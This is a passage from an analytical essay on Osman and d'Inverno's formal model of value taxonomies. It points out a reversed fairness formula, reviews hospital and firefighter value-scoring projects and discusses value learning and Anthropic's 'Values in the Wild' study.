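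A node with zero importance distorts this result too. The single parents give p2 an importance of 0, and the calculation leaves p2 out. Yet the formal definition of a context keeps every node, and Osman and d'Inverno describe removing irrelevant branches as an optional aid to reading. If p2 is counted, the same behaviour scores 0.95 / 3, or about 0.32. Dividing by total importance would solve this problem as well.

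### A formula that reverses the words

The most serious slip is in p1 itself. Osman and d'Inverno explain fairness in this community as not asking for more help than one volunteers. Their definition of a taxonomy gives the same condition, with offers outnumbering requests. But when they write p1 as a formula, it becomes

requests / offers > 1

which is true of people who ask for more than they offer. Take a member who asks for help ten times and offers it twice. Her ratio is 5, so she satisfies the property. The formula for degrees of satisfaction makes the same mistake. For ratios above 1 it is (R − 1) / (max R − 1), where R is the ratio and max R is the highest value that the designers allow. If max R is 5, she gets a perfect 1. A neighbour who asks twice and offers ten times has a ratio of 0.2 and gets 0.2 − 1 = −0.8. The app would rate the greedy member as entirely fair and the generous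 one as very unfair.

This is clearly a mistake. The volunteer whom nobody picks is a problem only if too many requests count against a member. The example also treats incentives to volunteer as helpful, but they would lower the ratio as written. Inverting the fraction to offers / requests corrects the direction. The mistake appears in both papers and remains in a February 2026 revision of the shorter one.

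The slip does not affect the general model, but it occurs in the step that the model is meant to make possible. Osman and d'Inverno expect communities to agree on the abstract concepts and engineers to write the properties. Members could therefore approve every word in the diagram without seeing the inequality that implements it. The formal notation made the mistake easy to demonstrate, but only to someone who tried a case. A community adopting such a system would benefit from asking for the scores of a few imaginary members before accepting the formula.

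### Doctors and firefighters

Osman and d'Inverno developed the model alongside work with doctors at Hospital del Mar in Barcelona. The hospital already had the four standard values of medical ethics: beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (avoiding harm), autonomy (respecting the patient's decisions) and justice. Three doctors agreed on their order of importance at the hospital: justice, non-maleficence, autonomy, then beneficence. Three more values emerged from discussion: cost efficiency, pain control and quality of life. In *Towards Value Awareness in the Medical Field*, Rodriguez-Soto, Osman and colleagues suggested that software could help staff decide when to follow a protocol and when to break it.

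To find out what the four values mean in practice, the researchers planned to show doctors patient cases. Each case describes an action and the patient's condition before and after it, and the doctor marks whether the action promoted, demoted or did not affect each value. According to Osman, an evolutionary algorithm would then search for the formulas that best fit the answers.

In *Towards Automating the Design of Value-Aligned Clinical Protocols*, Rodriguez-Soto, Osman and colleagues (2025) move from such judgements to recommendations. Their method estimates how far each possible action promotes each value, from −1 to 1, and keeps the Pareto-optimal actions, those that no other action matches on every value and beats on at least one. A user picks among these for each patient condition, and the choices together make up a protocol. The researchers state that the protocol aligns with all four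 values by construction, but this does not follow, because an action that scores 1 for autonomy and −1 for everything else is Pareto-optimal if no other action reaches 1 for autonomy. The researchers leave the effect on Hospital del Mar's own protocols to future work.

Work with firefighters started from the observation that fire services differ in their values. Many in Ecuador honour self-sacrifice, while the Catalan Fire Brigade puts its firefighters' safety first. In *Instilling Organisational Values in Firefighters through Simulation-Based Training*, Osman, Rodriguez-Soto and Sabater-Mir (2025) simulated a fire in a block of flats, with 400 possible states and five actions. After consulting members of the Catalan brigade, they scored each action for professionalism (adherence to procedure and safety) and proximity (a quick response to the community's needs), two values that often conflict.

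| Action, when it has a purpose | Professionalism | Proximity |
|---|---|---|
| Evacuate an occupant | 0 to 1, by conditions | 1 |
| Contain the fire | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Suppress it aggressively | 0.6 (0.3 if equipment is not ready) | 0.5 |
| Prepare equipment | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| Update knowledge | 1 | −0.5 |

Trainees would see their total for each value and the best sequences of actions they could have chosen. The table shows that such scores are hard to get right. Osman and colleagues say that entering a burning building unprepared can compromise professionalism, yet an evacuation never scores below 0 for professionalism while anyone is inside. At the start of the exercise the fire is moderate, four people are trapped, the equipment is not ready and information is poor. A firefighter who goes straight in loses two levels of health per rescue and, unless the fire dies down, is incapacitated by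 the second, with two people still in the building. Neither rescue lowers the professionalism score. When they published, the researchers had run the simulation but had not yet tried it in real training.

D'Inverno is not an author of the 2025 hospital and firefighter papers. Both projects attach a scoring function directly to each value instead of using the full taxonomy. They support the general idea that a value needs a checkable meaning, but they do not test the hierarchy, the coherence rule or the alignment formula.

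### Who supplies the taxonomy?

Osman and d'Inverno say the model's greatest challenge is applying it in practice. Somebody has to provide the concepts, links, importances and properties. The doctors were willing to do much of this, but users of an app may lack the time or skill. Osman and d'Inverno propose letting AI learn part of a taxonomy from past behaviour and having people approve or correct it, though they warn that this learning introduces errors. Combining many people's taxonomies is even harder. Existing methods can combine the importance people give to values, favouring either the greatest total satisfaction or the most equal treatment, but they cannot yet merge whole taxonomies with different nodes.

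Value learning is the main alternative to writing everything by hand. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) divide it into two tasks. An algorithm first learns what each value means from pairs of action sequences, each pair rated by how much better one sequence serves the value than the other. It then infers from an agent's actions how much weight the agent gives to each value.

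They tested the method on simulated agents. In a firefighter scenario with the same two values, the learned meanings predicted which of two sequences was better in over 98% of cases, and the inferred weights were almost exact. In the second test, drivers chose routes on a map of Shanghai roads. One driver gave sustainability, comfort and efficiency weights of 0, 0.33 and 0.67. The algorithm inferred 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45 but still predicted 95% of that driver's preferences. It may not be possible to tell from behaviour alone which values lie behind it, because fast roads also saved fuel, and a driver who cared only about time and comfort therefore looked like one who also cared about the environment.

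Learning from examples could catch an error like the one in uHelp, since people who saw the member with ten requests and two offers would presumably call her unfair. But it needs a lot of data (the firefighter test used 10,000 rated pairs), and Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues assume that everyone in a society means the same thing by each value, which was not true of the single parents and the volunteers for older people. They acknowledge this limit and suggest adding Osman and d'Inverno's taxonomies to their method, so the two approaches may be complementary.

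Language models can also help build taxonomies of values. In *Values in the Wild* (2025), Saffron Huang, Esin Durmus and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic used a model to identify the values that its assistant Claude expressed in several hundred thousand conversations. They found 3,307 values and grouped them into a hierarchy under five broad headings. The values varied with context, as Osman and d'Inverno would expect. But the hierarchy records what an AI system expressed and ends in specific labels, whereas Osman and d'Inverno's taxonomies are meant to represent what a community wants and end in conditions that a computer can check. The hierarchy could suggest nodes for such a taxonomy, but people would still have to decide which values they endorse and what would count as satisfying them.

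### AI as an aid to human judgement

D'Inverno's views on AI, which he sets out with Osman, resemble his views on music, where he favours systems that support people's own practice. He and Osman want AI to behave in line with human values and to make individuals and organisations more aware of the values they act on. They insist that a taxonomy, even one learned by a machine, must represent what matters to the people concerned, not to the AI. They base their case for urgency on the spread of AI through everyday life and on whether people can trust it, not on a prediction of catastrophe.

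They are optimistic about what formal reasoning can add. In the shorter paper they write that "whilst humans are not always coherent, AI systems can be", and conclude that AI can help people become more coherent. But coherence in their sense concerns only how the importances fit together, so a taxonomy containing the reversed p1 can still be coherent.

In their research plan, Osman and d'Inverno go beyond helping people reflect and suggest that agents, human or artificial, could negotiate by persuading each other to adopt new values or change the importance of old ones. They see this as a way to reach agreements that would otherwise be impossible. A company could use the same technique to make its customers want what it sells, and they propose no limits on who may try to change whose values.
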